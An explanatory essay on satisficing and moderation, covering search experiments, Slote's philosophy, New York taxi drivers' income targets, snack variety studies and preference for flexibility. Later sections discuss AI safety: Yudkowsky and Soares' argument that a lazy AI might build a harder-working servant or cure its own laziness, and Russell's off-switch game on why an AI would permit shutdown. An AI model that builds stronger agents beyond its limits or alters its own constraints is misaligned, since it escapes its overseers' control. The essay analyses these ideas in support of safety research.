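Outside a laboratory it is hard to tell whether someone has missed the best option, because only she knows what she wants. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, avoided this problem by having undergraduates at New York University choose among dollar prizes, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. For example, an option might read "nine minus four plus two minus three" and be worth $4. A set contained 10, 20 or 40 options, and every option in it had either three operations or seven. The values came from an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, cut off at $35. The students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand, so they had the information that the optimal rule requires.

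In the basic version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit, and each received the value of two of those choices, picked at random. They missed the best prize almost 38 percent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17 percent of what they could have had. They missed it 7 percent of the time when choosing among ten simple sums and 65 percent of the time when choosing among forty complicated ones, where the average loss was $7.12.

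Final choices alone don't show how the students searched, so Caplin, Dean and Martin gave the same sets to 76 students under different rules. Each student had two minutes and could change her selection at any time. The computer then paid her for the option she had selected at a random moment, which she learned only afterwards. This gave her a reason to always keep the best option she had found so far selected, so each change of selection recorded a step in her search. Failure rates were mostly higher than in the basic version, ranging from 11 percent in the easiest condition to 81 percent in the hardest.

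The records look like Simon's model. When students switched options, they nearly always switched to a higher prize, and 68 of the 76 fitted the pattern of examining options one at a time and keeping the best. For these 68, Caplin and colleagues estimated a reservation level in each condition, the prize below which students tended to keep looking and above which they tended to stop. The researchers counted a student as having stopped only if she submitted her choice while a better option was still on the screen.

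| Options in the set | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A single dollar threshold for each condition matches about 86 percent of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums are simple and about 78 percent when they are complicated. Stopping at random would match 50 percent.

Two other explanations fit the results less well. Students who found a large prize early stopped quickly, which they would not have done if they had searched for a fixed length of time. The other explanation is that students read every option but made arithmetic mistakes, which would have to be implausibly large. Even a model with errors that large predicts that students would miss the best of forty complicated sums 44 percent of the time, but they missed it 81 percent of the time. Students who were that bad at arithmetic would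 also have switched to worse prizes more often than these students did.

Reservation levels fell with complexity at every set size, as optimal search predicts, because a longer sum takes more effort to read and *R* falls as *c* rises. They also rose with the size of the set, which optimal search does not predict. The equation for *R* does not include the number of options, because the value of one more look is the same whether ten or forty options are left.

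This departure is larger than it may appear. For an exponential distribution with mean 4, the rule is *R* = 4 ln(4/*c*). In the basic version with simple sums, the estimated levels were $10.05 for ten options and $16.38 for forty, though the sums were equally hard. A student who stops at $10.05 acts as if reading one more sum costs her about 32 cents, while one who stops at $16.38 acts as if it costs less than 7 cents.

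Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students may have searched too much in the large sets, or that they brought a habit from ordinary life, where going through a larger selection also teaches people what is available. The students may instead have judged each prize against the best one they expected in the set. The best of ten prizes averages about $11.70, the best of twenty about $14.40 and the best of forty about $17.10, and the students' standards also rose with set size. That would be close to Simon's rising aspiration level, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

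The students don't seem to have taken a further chance to optimize in the two-minute version. As time passed, the computer was more likely to have fixed the payment already, so looking became less valuable and an optimal searcher would have steadily lowered her standard. A declining standard fitted the choices no better than a constant one. The students' standards were somewhat lower than in the basic version in four of the six conditions, so they may have made a rough overall adjustment. Caplin and colleagues think the students were following a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, which was Simon's original idea.

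A satisficer's choice also depends on which options she sees first. About half the students in the two-minute version worked down the screen from the top, and these students did worse when the best prize was near the bottom. The order matters even more to a satisficer who searches with a good tool. Her standard is only a minimum, so if a program lists every available option from best to worst, she will take the top one and stop, however extreme it is.

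On the whole, the experiment supports the prediction that this kind of moderation erodes when search improves. The students' standards changed with the effort of searching, though clumsily. When Caplin and colleagues presented purely numerical options, students made hardly any mistakes, which is why the experiment used words. Simon mentioned a similar case from business in his Nobel lecture. American firms were thought to have cut their average inventories significantly after they adopted formal procedures for calculating when and how much to reorder. This was a passing remark rather than a study, but it fits the prediction, since managers kept their old stock levels while better ones were hard to calculate and changed them when the calculation became routine.

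But the students had no reason to be moderate in what they wanted, since each extra dollar was as welcome as the one before. The task shows how people stop looking when they would still like more, but not whether they would ever turn down more if it took no effort to get.

### Declining more when more is free

Slote thinks that people do turn down a better option, and that doing so can be rational. This goes further than Simon, who held that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about. The office worker who leaves a free snack in the refrigerator doesn't choose that way, and neither does a house seller whom Slote describes. The seller's agent has a firm offer at a good price, and the buyer doesn't expect an answer for several days. The agent advises waiting, since a better offer may come in and the present one is safe. The seller accepts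 at once anyway because the price is good enough, not because of nerves or a dislike of haggling.

Slote finds two reasons for such choices. One is that the better option is much more than the person needs. Many people offered one or two free copies of the morning paper take one, even if a second would be no trouble to carry. The other reason is that the person is fine as she is. For example, a hotel guest reading a free newspaper declines when an anxious new employee offers to exchange it for an identical copy. The first reason doesn't apply here, because the guest does want a newspaper. The old copy's only advantage is that the guest already has it.

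The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that someone who chooses moderate wealth has a reason to choose it, since it is good enough, but has no reason to choose it *over* great wealth. Slote replies that people often choose sensibly without a reason for preferring one option to the other. Arthur Balfour, the British politician, reportedly spent twenty minutes deciding between two staircases that led to the same party, and he would have done better to pick one. This reply works only when the options are tied, and they are not tied for a person who admits that great wealth would make her better off. Slote's stronger reply is that "this is far more than I need" is a reason for a moderate person to refuse, even though it would never persuade a maximizer.

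A critic might accept lack of need as a reason, but only as a tiebreaker. The newspaper case can't refute this view, because a second copy makes nobody better off. Slote calls the view unstable because, if lack of need counts for something, it would be odd for the tiniest benefit to outweigh it every time. That may be odd, but it isn't contradictory. Slote therefore has to rely on the snack and wish cases, where readers may not share his reaction.

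Another objection comes from Donald Davidson's account of weakness of will, on which a person acts weakly if she intentionally does one thing while judging that another would be better. Someone who wishes for modest comfort while admitting that riches would be better for her seems to fit this description. Slote answers that she can think the *result* is less good for her without having to think the *choice* is worse, just as a person who sacrifices her own interests for somebody else can believe she did the best thing she could. The answer succeeds, but it makes the person who wishes for modest comfort look less like an exception to maximizing, because her choice now comes out best by a standard other than her own welfare. This is a further reason to treat her moderation as part of what she wants rather than as a way of searching.

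If Slote is right, this kind of moderation should persist when search improves. The person with a single wish can have anything she can name, so she effectively has perfect search already, and she still asks only for enough.

The house seller is a less secure case. Slote concedes in a footnote that a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 may well take the $90,000, since accepting a higher offer doesn't involve the grubbing of holding out for one. If a program could find the highest bidder in a second, the seller could get the $90,000 without holding out, and would take it. The seller's apparent contentment with a good price was therefore partly a distaste for the effort and attitude that getting a better one required, and better search removes the need for both.

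### Laziness in a more capable agent

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in the If Anyone Builds It supplement on laziness. A lazy agent is not necessarily easy to satisfy, and a smarter agent with more resources gets much more done with the same effort. Laziness may therefore not make such an agent safe, even though lazy people seem safe because becoming a tyrant takes effort.

The exponential case gives an idea of how much more. Suppose a lazy agent never spends more than an hour on a decision and can examine ten options in that time. The best of the ten will be worth about 2.9 on average. If the agent becomes a thousand times faster, it will examine 10,000 options in the hour, and the best will be worth about 9.8 on average. It is as lazy as before, but it now chooses options that the slower agent would almost never have found.

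Their other argument concerns a lazy person who builds a hard-working servant. Even if she doesn't hate work and only wants the job finished, she has no particular reason to avoid building the servant when that is about as easy as doing the job herself. *Can we just make it lazy?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It*, says that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", and adds that a lazy AI wouldn't mind curing its own laziness if it found a lazy enough way to do so.

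People have delegated work for thousands of years without this result, but they could only delegate to other people. A gardener works limited hours and doesn't want to extend the lawn beyond the employer's land. A lazy employer's results may therefore be modest partly because the staff also have limited time and ambitions.

These arguments show that a limit on effort alone does not keep outcomes moderate, because outcomes become extreme even when the agent stays within its limit. A fixed aspiration level does better against the first argument, since an agent that needs 0.8 will stop at 0.8 however fast it searches. It fails against the second because it sets only a minimum, and a servant who delivers a thousand times too much still meets it. An agent that gets no value from anything beyond enough has the same problem. It has no reason to want the excess but no reason to prevent it either,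 so it will build the tireless servant if that is the easiest one to build.

The arguments don't refute the kind of moderation Slote describes, at least when the person counts "far more than I need" as a reason to refuse. She would turn down the tireless servant for the same reason she turned down the pot of gold, or she would want a servant who knew when to stop.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI trained to be lazy would end up with anything so stable. A planner that simply pushes the world in some direction has a simple structure, they argue. One that pushes a little, doesn't push too much, builds nothing else that pushes harder and doesn't try too hard to get the amount exactly right has a complicated structure, and they expect training to produce only a surface imitation of it. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem and describe their stories about lazy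 people as simplifications of it, so the stories shouldn't carry much weight on their own. Slote's view of children fits theirs up to a point. He thinks that moderation doesn't come naturally, and that parents and teachers have a hard time instilling it. But he also thinks that most adults end up with some of it, which suggests that learning can produce the complicated structure in at least one kind of mind. (Whether methods for making AI systems satisfice can do the same is a separate question.)

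Even a person who wants only enough has to decide how sure she wants to be of having it. This question doesn't arise in Slote's fairy tale because he stipulates that she is certain never to need more than she wishes for. He admits that there is no such guarantee in ordinary life, which is another reason he gives for taking the $90,000. A bigger reserve always makes it a little more certain that she will have enough. Most people stop adding to their reserves because saving is hard and insurance is expensive. Someone with modest needs could accumulate a great deal just to be safer if doing so took no effort and used up nothing else she wanted.

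## New York taxi drivers, daily targets and experience

Taxi drivers can show what happens to a "good enough" standard when people apply it every working day for years. New York drivers who don't own a cab usually lease one for a 12-hour shift. They pay a fixed fee plus fuel, keep all fares and tips, and can stop whenever they like. Most stop before the 12 hours are up.

Under standard economic theory, a taxi driver should work longer on days when pay is unusually good. One good day hardly changes her lifetime wealth, so it gives her no reason to want more free time overall. It does give her a reason to work more that day and rest on another. Economists measure this response by the wage elasticity of hours, the percentage change in hours worked when hourly pay rises by 1 percent. Under the theory, this elasticity should be positive.

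Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found that drivers tended to work fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They used three samples of trip sheets, the forms on which drivers recorded their fares: 712 shifts from 1988, 1,044 from 1990 and 70, by 13 drivers, from 1994. In the two large samples, their estimates of the elasticity of hours with respect to hourly pay ranged from about −0.9 to −1.3 after they corrected for errors in the sheets. In the small sample, the elasticity was close to zero. They concluded that drivers aim for a certain income each day and stop when they reach it, which happens sooner on a good day. A driver who always stops at *T* dollars when pay is *W* dollars an hour works *T*/*W* hours, so her elasticity is −1.

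A daily target is an expensive way to earn money. Suppose that a driver wants $200 a day, and that pay is $20 an hour on one day and $40 on the next. Here is what she takes in for 15 hours of work under three rules:

| Rule | Hours at $20 | Hours at $40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at $200 | 10 | 5 | $400 |
| Work the same hours every day | 7.5 | 7.5 | $450 |
| Work longer when pay is good | 5 | 10 | $500 |

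She could earn an extra $50 just by ignoring how the day is going.

Inexperienced drivers had an average elasticity of about −1, significantly lower than experienced drivers in two of the three samples. This suggests that inexperienced drivers are more likely to work to a daily target, but the comparison is between different people. Experienced drivers may have given up their targets, or drivers who kept theirs may have quit before they became experienced.

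### Farber's challenge

Errors in the records can produce a negative elasticity by themselves, because hourly pay is calculated by dividing the day's income by the day's hours. If a driver takes in $200 in eight hours but her sheet shows ten, she seems to have worked a longer day for lower hourly pay. Camerer and colleagues addressed this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day to estimate what each driver could earn. The economist Henry Farber objected that this doesn't remove the effect of anything that influences all drivers on a given day. If freezing weather sends many of them home early, the rest may find passengers more easily, so hourly pay will be high and hours short even though nobody has a target.

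Farber (2005), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, looked instead at whether drivers stopped after each trip. With hours worked and other circumstances held constant, an extra $100 in earnings raised the chance of stopping by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, estimated the targets themselves and found that each driver's target varied greatly from day to day and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

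These studies were still small. By 2008 every New York cab recorded its trips electronically, and for *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) obtained the records of all trips from 2009 to 2013, about 180 million a year. He studied a random sample of 8,802 drivers, who had worked about five million shifts, and estimated each day's pay from the earnings of a separate sample of drivers. The elasticity was about 0.37 on day shifts and 0.63 on night shifts, so when pay was 10 percent higher, night drivers worked about 6 percent longer. Day drivers have to hand over the cab in the afternoon, which limits how far they can respond. When he used each driver's own recorded pay instead, the elasticity was slightly negative, at −0.10. His earlier objection also applies to using other drivers' earnings, but bad weather of the kind just described would make the elasticity look lower than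 it is.

The paper's title refers to a popular story in which rain brings drivers so much business that they reach their targets early and go home when people most want a cab. Farber found that cabs were indeed scarcer in the rain, by about 7 percent. The drivers on the road had passengers for more of each hour, but traffic was slower, and hourly earnings were no higher than in dry weather. Drivers therefore can't have been reaching their targets sooner. Farber thinks some of them dislike driving in the rain.

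Farber also estimated a separate elasticity for each of nearly 2,500 regular drivers. The estimates were negative for about 25 percent of the day drivers and 11 percent of the night drivers, but hardly any were below −0.5. The version he published in 2015 added an analysis of drivers' decisions to stop work, which depended strongly on hours worked and at best weakly on income.

### Learning and leaving

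To study experience, Farber picked out about 17,000 drivers who did not drive in 2009 but started later. They responded more strongly to good days as they gained experience. Their elasticity was about 0.3 in their second week (he counted seven shifts as a week), 0.6 after six months and 0.7 from the third year on. It was positive even in the first week, so he did not find the daily targets that Camerer and colleagues had reported among beginners.

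Drivers' average response to pay can improve with experience even if no driver learns anything, because those who respond poorly may quit. Suppose that half of all new drivers stop at $200 a day, the other half work longer when pay is good, and nobody ever changes. Over the two days in the table, they take in $400 and $500 respectively. Leasing a cab for two day shifts cost up to $230 in 2013, which leaves $170 and $270 before fuel. If another job pays $225 for the same 15 hours ($15 an hour), the drivers with targets will quit and the others will stay. The average remaining driver will then respond much better to pay than the average new driver did.

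Drivers with lower elasticities did tend to leave early in New York. Those who quit within 12 shifts had an elasticity of only 0.08 in that time, while those who stayed longer had between 0.20 and 0.23 over their first 12 shifts. But drivers who went on to work more than 300 shifts began at 0.23. If nobody had learned, the departure of the others could hardly have raised the average above that, yet it reached about 0.6 within a year. Most of the increase must therefore have come from individual drivers learning. The later rise from 0.6 to 0.7 is harder to attribute, since departures after the first year may have contributed to it.

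Drivers who learn to respond to pay haven't necessarily given up a daily target rule. New drivers also became better at earning money per hour, and they may have become better at recognizing a good day while it was still going on, which a driver must do before she can choose to work longer that day.

As drivers gained experience, they got better at choosing which days to work long hours, but they still wanted time off and did not work as much as they could. Among those who drove for more than 52 weeks in Farber's data, hourly takings rose from about $26 in the fourth week to $32 in the third year and beyond, partly because the city raised fares in September 2012. Over the same period, their average shift shortened from 9.8 hours to 8.7. Farber also cites an estimate that drivers' hours had an elasticity of −0.2 in response to the lasting fare increases of 1996 and 2004, meaning that they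 worked slightly less when fares rose. The complete-objective account predicts this, because a lasting increase makes drivers richer and lets them take more time off.

### Targets that move

Defenders of targets replied that economists should have been looking for targets based on what drivers expect to earn. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin had proposed that people compare an outcome with what they recently expected, and that falling a dollar short hurts more than an extra dollar pleases. Under this theory, a driver who expects a busy Friday starts with a higher target and plans a longer shift, so high earnings can make her quit early only if she didn't expect them.

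Farber's version of the theory shows how large a surprise in pay has to be before the target stops mattering. Suppose a driver expects to earn $25 an hour for eight hours, which gives her a target of $200. Suppose also that a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her below the target as above it, and that her elasticity would be 0.5 if she had no target. Farber's formula implies that she will stop at exactly $200 if pay is between about $23.50 and $26.90 an hour. She will stop before reaching $200 if pay is lower than that, and work past it if pay is higher.

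Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, applied this idea to Farber's earlier data. They gave each driver a target for hours as well as income, and set each target at the driver's average so far for that day of the week. The decision to stop depended on hours but not income on days when early earnings were higher than expected, and the reverse when they were lower. So drivers seemed to stop near whichever target they reached second. Without targets, it should make little difference whether early earnings beat expectations, so this result is evidence that drivers have them. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the theory would also have allowed drivers to stop near the target they reached first. An earlier version of the paper found that opposite pattern, which Crawford and Meng attribute to a flaw in how they had divided the days.

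Farber tested the new theory on the complete records. Drivers could not have predicted only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings, so targets of this kind could explain little of when people drive. He also looked separately at the half of all days on which average pay was within 2 percent of what drivers could have expected. Those days fall well within the range where, under the theory, drivers should stop at their targets, giving an elasticity of −1, but he estimated 0.38.

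Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, nevertheless found an effect of income in the same kind of records. They note that a third of day drivers and a seventh of night drivers had negative elasticities in the published version of Farber's study. Using all trips from 2013, they estimated how earnings affect the chance that a driver stops after 8.5 hours, which is normally 13.2 percent. An extra 10 percent of income, about $26, raised this chance by 3 percent, to roughly 13.6 percent. Earning the whole $26 in the eighth hour raised it by 10 percent, to about 14.5 percent, while earning it in the first four hours had little or no effect.

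A fixed daily target can't produce this pattern, because a dollar would count the same whenever the driver earned it. Thakral and Tô suggest that the target adjusts during the shift. In their model, it adjusts by about 40 percent of any unexpected change in earnings within an hour and about 90 percent within four hours. A driver who earned more than expected in the morning has come to count on the extra money by mid-afternoon. If she earned it in the last hour, she still feels ahead and is more willing to go home.

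They also considered more ordinary explanations. An expected slowdown in business doesn't explain why drivers stopped, since a good hour tends to be followed by another. To separate the effect of income from that of tiredness, they isolated the earnings that came from faster traffic, and earnings from the most recent hour still had a strong effect. Lack of cash doesn't explain it either, because drivers who owned their cabs reacted more strongly than the rest.

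*Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, a study from Singapore, examined bad luck that affects one driver at a time. When a passenger books a cab and doesn't turn up, the driver loses a fare but learns little about how the rest of the day will go. Drivers' responses, including how they differed with income and between types of drivers, were consistent with income targets.

### What practice removes

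Targets that fade as drivers gain experience were probably rules of thumb that skill replaces, while targets that skilled drivers keep may be part of what they want. The evidence against a fixed daily target is strong, since it hardly shows up in Farber's records even among beginners. The reaction to a lucky last hour seems more durable. Thakral and Tô found that it was no larger among new drivers than among established ones and did not change significantly as new drivers gained experience, although the study could follow new drivers for at most nine months.

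Drivers may keep using daily targets because they lose too little money to notice, so the habit's persistence alone doesn't show that they want to work this way. The average day's pay differed from expectations by only about 3 percent. Suppose a driver makes $25.75 an hour on one day and $24.25 on the next. With a target of $200, she works about 7.8 hours on the first day and 8.2 on the second. If she worked the longer hours on the better-paid day instead, she would earn 72 cents more over both days. A driver could make a mistake this small for thirty years. The textbook example makes targets look like a mistake that experience should soon correct, because pay doubles overnight and the loss is much larger. An agent that could detect a 72-cent loss would give up the habit if it was only a mistake, but would keep it if being ahead for the day was worth more than 72 cents to it.

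A target can also help with self-control. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson studied 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, many of whom treated the cash they needed that day as their target. The work is exhausting, and Dupas and Robinson suggest that the rule keeps drivers from quitting too early, which would mean it makes them work more. Even experienced drivers would keep such a rule as long as they were tempted to quit, but an agent that never tired wouldn't need it.

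Learning and departure also remove different kinds of moderation. A driver who learns how much income she loses by stopping early will change her habits only if she decides the free time isn't worth it. Competition can force drivers out regardless of why they stop early. Imagine two drivers who both go home early on good days, one out of habit and the other to have supper with her children. They take in the same amount and pay the same lease, so if they can't make a living, both have to leave. This effect seems to have been weak in New York, where departures explain little of the change and veterans could afford shorter shifts. It would be stronger in a trade with thinner margins. If the lease rose far enough, the only drivers left would be those willing to keep working on good days, even if nobody's values had changed.

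## Snacks chosen weeks ahead and uncertainty about future tastes

On the value-uncertainty account, people spread their choices because they don't know what they will like. Simonson (1990), in *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior*, reported the best-known experiment on this. Students chose one of six snacks for each of three weekly class meetings. Some chose all three snacks at the first meeting, while others chose each one on the day they would eat it. Of those who chose in advance, 64 percent picked three different snacks, compared with 9 percent of those who chose week by week.

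Both groups chose from the same six snacks, so missing options can't explain the difference. Simonson attributed it partly to uncertainty about future preferences and partly to a wish to simplify the decision. The second explanation looks weaker, because variety doesn't seem to save effort. In *Diversification Bias*, Read and Loewenstein (1995) timed people choosing several snacks and found that they chose faster when all the snacks had to be identical than when they could mix them.

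### When variety is a sensible hedge

Suppose a student must choose today which snack she will eat in each of the next two weeks. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she will like chocolate and not peanuts, and a 40 percent chance of the reverse. Her taste will be the same in both weeks. A snack she likes is worth 1 to her, and the other is worth 0.

If she orders chocolate twice, she has a 60 percent chance of getting two good snacks, for an average of 1.2. One of each gives her exactly one good snack. Uncertainty alone doesn't give her a reason to mix, unless good snacks also have diminishing returns for her. If the value of the two weeks is the square root of the total number of good snacks, ordering chocolate twice is worth 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, and ordering one of each is worth 1. She then does better with one of each unless she is more than about 71 percent sure which snack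 she will want.

A little evidence would be enough for her to order the same snack twice. Suppose she tastes both snacks, and a tasting points to the right one four times out of five. She becomes 86 percent sure of chocolate if it points to chocolate, or 73 percent sure of peanuts if it points to peanuts, and orders that snack both times.

Variety doesn't help against passing moods. If her taste each week is independent of other weeks, with a 60 percent chance that she wants chocolate, ordering peanuts for the second week lowers her chance of a good snack that week from 60 to 40 percent, which no amount of caution justifies. When the schedule is fixed in advance, variety protects her against a lasting mistake about what she likes, and tasting the snacks should reduce her need for that protection.

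### Testing hedging against other explanations

Read and Loewenstein ran this test by repeating the snack experiment with 378 students in 16 classes and letting some of them taste every snack before choosing. The table shows five of their seven conditions.

| How students chose | Chose three different snacks | Average number of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Week by week | 8% | 1.61 |
| Week by week, told of the plan and reminded of earlier choices | 16% | 1.66 |
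| All at once | 45% | 2.27 |
| All at once, after tasting every snack | 46% | 2.29 |
| All at once, with samples of every snack to follow | 34% | 2.14 |

The original result held up, but tasting made no difference, so the best estimate is that none of the extra variety comes from hedging against unfamiliar snacks. However, each condition had only about 50 students, so chance could have hidden a modest effect. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that tasting could have removed up to two-fifths of the gap between choosing all at once and choosing week by week.

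The other rows concern two further explanations. If students had mixed their snacks to find out what they liked, promising them free samples or letting them taste the snacks beforehand should have reduced variety. The small drop with promised samples was not statistically significant. If students who chose week by week had wanted variety but forgotten what they had eaten, reminders should have increased variety, but they hardly did.

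Nobody learns much from another bite of a Snickers bar. This may seem to weaken the test, but it also means that students had little lasting uncertainty about the snacks to begin with. The test can't rule out that a student might fear going off chocolate by next week, since tasting it today doesn't settle that.

If so, the fear was mostly unfounded. In the second and third weeks, the researchers asked students who had chosen in advance whether they would now prefer something else. Of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. The students could not swap snacks, so they had little to gain by admitting to a poor choice.

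Read and Loewenstein think people plan too much variety for two reasons. One is that people imagine the occasions closer together than they will be, so they expect to be tired of a snack they last ate a week ago. Students who planned two of one snack and one of another put the odd one in the middle 65 percent of the time, as people would if they expected to need a break. Those who chose week by week did so 28 percent of the time, and chance would give a third. In a second experiment, with hypothetical snacks, students planned an average of 2.17 kinds for three weekly occasions. Students who had first planned snacks for three consecutive days, which made them think about the longer gap between weekly snacks, planned only 1.90 for the weekly occasions. A smaller test with real snacks found a difference in the same direction but was not conclusive.

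The other reason is that people treat choices they make together as a bundle, and a mixture seems right for a bundle. The researchers tested this on Halloween at two neighboring houses. Some children chose any two candy bars from two similar kinds at one house, while others chose one bar at each house, less than a minute apart. All 13 children who chose both bars at one house took one of each kind, but only 12 of the 25 who chose separately did, about as many as if they had chosen at random. Both groups ended up with two bars in a bucket to eat later, so their uncertainty about future tastes should have been the same.

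Thirteen children is a tiny sample, but later studies support the general pattern. Maimaran (2020), in *Children's Variety Seeking in Food Choices*, found that children aged four to nine also chose more variety when they made all their choices on one day than when they chose over several days. Read, Antonides and colleagues (2001), in *Which Is Better*, had people choose two music tracks to hear one after the other. People chose more mixed pairs when they picked both tracks at once, though they liked the less varied pairs most.

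Much of this moderation therefore has causes other than hedging. A person who overestimates how quickly she will tire of chocolate has misjudged her own objective, and one who picks a mix because she is choosing several snacks at once is using a rule of thumb. Both habits should weaken in an agent that predicts or calculates better, even if it has nothing left to learn about its values.

### Keeping options open

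Another way to deal with unknown tastes is to put off the choice. If the student with the 60 percent guess will eat only one snack and has to order it today, she orders chocolate and can expect 0.6. If she can choose on the day, she will get a snack she likes, worth 1. Keeping peanuts available is therefore worth 0.4 to her, even though she would never order them today.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, gave this idea its standard form. A person who knows her future tastes values a menu at exactly the value of its best item, so adding a worse item gains her nothing. Kreps considered people who never mind extra options, and for whom two menus combined can be better than either one alone. He showed that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. In the simplest version, a menu *M* is worth

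*V*(*M*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × max *u*(*x*, *s*),

where *s* runs over the tastes the person might turn out to have, *p*(*s*) is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the items *x* in the menu. With two snacks, flexibility is worth the smaller of the two probabilities. It falls from 0.4 to 0.1 as the student goes from 60 to 90 percent sure, and to nothing when she is certain.

The "as if" matters because someone might keep options open for other reasons, such as enjoying having a choice. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, work out how a person's choice of menus must relate to her later choices from them if she correctly anticipates her tastes. They also cover people who overlook some of the tastes they turn out to have. The students who planned three snacks and then wanted their favorite again seem to have made the opposite mistake, preparing for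 changes of taste that never came.

The student also has a better reason to buy a variety if her mood varies from week to week and she can decide each week which snack to eat, rather than following a fixed schedule. Two chocolate bars are worth 1.2 on average. If she buys one of each snack, she eats the one she wants in the first week, and the other has a 48 percent chance of suiting her in the second. The total is 1.48, so variety is better even if she is not risk-averse. Buying one of each remains better until she is more than about 71 percent sure that she will want chocolate in any given week.

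Researchers disagree about why families buy more varied yogurt when they buy more at a time, perhaps because a family can decide each morning which yogurt to open. Read and Loewenstein regard the variety as the same bias they saw in students. *Testing a Theory of Strategic Multi-Product Choice* (Fox and Semple, 2024) models shoppers who buy a stock and then consider what will be left each time they choose what to eat. In three choice experiments and a large set of yogurt purchases, rational planning under uncertainty about future preferences fitted behavior better than a diversification bias did. The two conclusions are compatible, because variety gave the students no extra flexibility when they had to follow a fixed schedule.

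Uncertainty is harder to identify from choices alone. Salisbury and Feinberg (2008), in *Future Preference Uncertainty and Diversification*, used simulations to show that greater uncertainty about future choices could produce effects as large as those in the earlier experiments. Hutchinson, Zauberman and Meyer objected to interpreting this sort of randomness in choices as uncertainty about future tastes. A rational person unsure of her future tastes would still make the same best choice each time she faced the same options, whereas a person whose thinking is noisy would not. A statistical model can fit the same choices whether they are attributed to uncertainty or to noisy thinking.

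Hedging should fade as people learn their tastes, and there is some evidence for this. In *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) found that people tend to spread money or snacks over whatever groups the options come in, but that those with more relevant experience or stronger preferences do so less. This support is modest, because later researchers could not reliably reproduce the effect in a candy-choosing task from the same work. Some variety remains even when people know what they want at the time. Just over half of the students who chose week by week still ate at least two kinds of snack.

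### Being unsure what one prefers now

So far the student has been unsure only about the future, but many people also seem unsure about the choice in front of them. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people to choose between the same pairs of lotteries several times. Sometimes the repetitions were far apart, so a changed answer could reflect forgetting or a change of mood. At other times people knew in advance that they would get the same question three times in a row. A large majority changed their answers in both cases. On some questions, people could pay a small fee to have a simulated coin toss decide for them.

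People randomize over a wide range of choices. In *Ranges of Randomization*, the same researchers gave people lists of questions in which one option stayed fixed while the other gradually improved. Someone with settled preferences would switch once, when the changing option became better. Most people instead chose to randomize in most of the questions.

This may not be direct evidence of unsettled preferences, because a coin toss isn't a hedge in the way that a mixed bag is. If the student with the 60 percent guess let a coin decide, she would have only a 50 percent chance of getting a snack she likes. For anyone who only maximizes expected value, tossing a coin can never beat picking the better option, so paying for the toss requires another motive. Adeney designed an experiment to separate the possible motives for mixing. Most of the mixing was consistent with choices that vary randomly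 from moment to moment. A liking for mixtures and an inability to rank the options each accounted for only a small share.

Another approach is to ask people how sure they are. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), had people put a price on lotteries and then say how likely it was that the price was close to what the lottery was worth to them. People generally respond too weakly to probabilities, treating a 10 percent chance and a 90 percent chance as more alike than they are. Those who were less sure of their answers did this more. Enke and Graeber explain it as a compromise between a person's rough judgment and some default in the middle. For example, a person whose judgment is 90 on a scale of 100 and whose default is 50 answers 70 if she gives the two equal weight.

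Such moderate answers needn't come from uncertainty about values. A person may know exactly how much she likes money and still find a lottery hard to price. *Behavioral Attenuation* (2024), by Enke, Graeber, Ryan Oprea and Jeffrey Yang, reports more than 30 experiments on topics ranging from saving to forecasting. In 93 percent of them, people who were less sure of their decisions responded less to changes in relevant facts. People also responded too weakly in the tasks that had objectively correct answers. Doubt about values can't explain those responses, so limited thinking must account for at least some of the pattern.

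Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) compared lotteries, which pay the amount in one randomly drawn box of money, with riskless payments equal to the average of all the boxes. People's valuations of the two were distorted in much the same way. Critics replied that many participants had misunderstood the task, so the size of the effect is in dispute.

Cognitive uncertainty therefore doesn't clearly distinguish the value-uncertainty account from the bounded-search account, although the two make different predictions about a more capable agent. A calculator should eliminate middling answers that people give because the arithmetic is hard, but it won't make people any surer of how much they mind losing.

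### Machines that are unsure what people want

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building this kind of caution into AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behavior. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, shows why such a machine might let people switch it off.

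Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is 2. If it waits for her to decide, she will allow the action when it is good and switch the machine off when it is bad, so the average is 6. In general, waiting for an owner who makes no mistakes gives E[max(*U*, 0)], where *U* is the value of the action to her. Acting or shutting down without asking gives at most max(E[*U*], 0), which is never larger. The machine leaves the switch alone for the same reason that the student pays to keep peanuts available.

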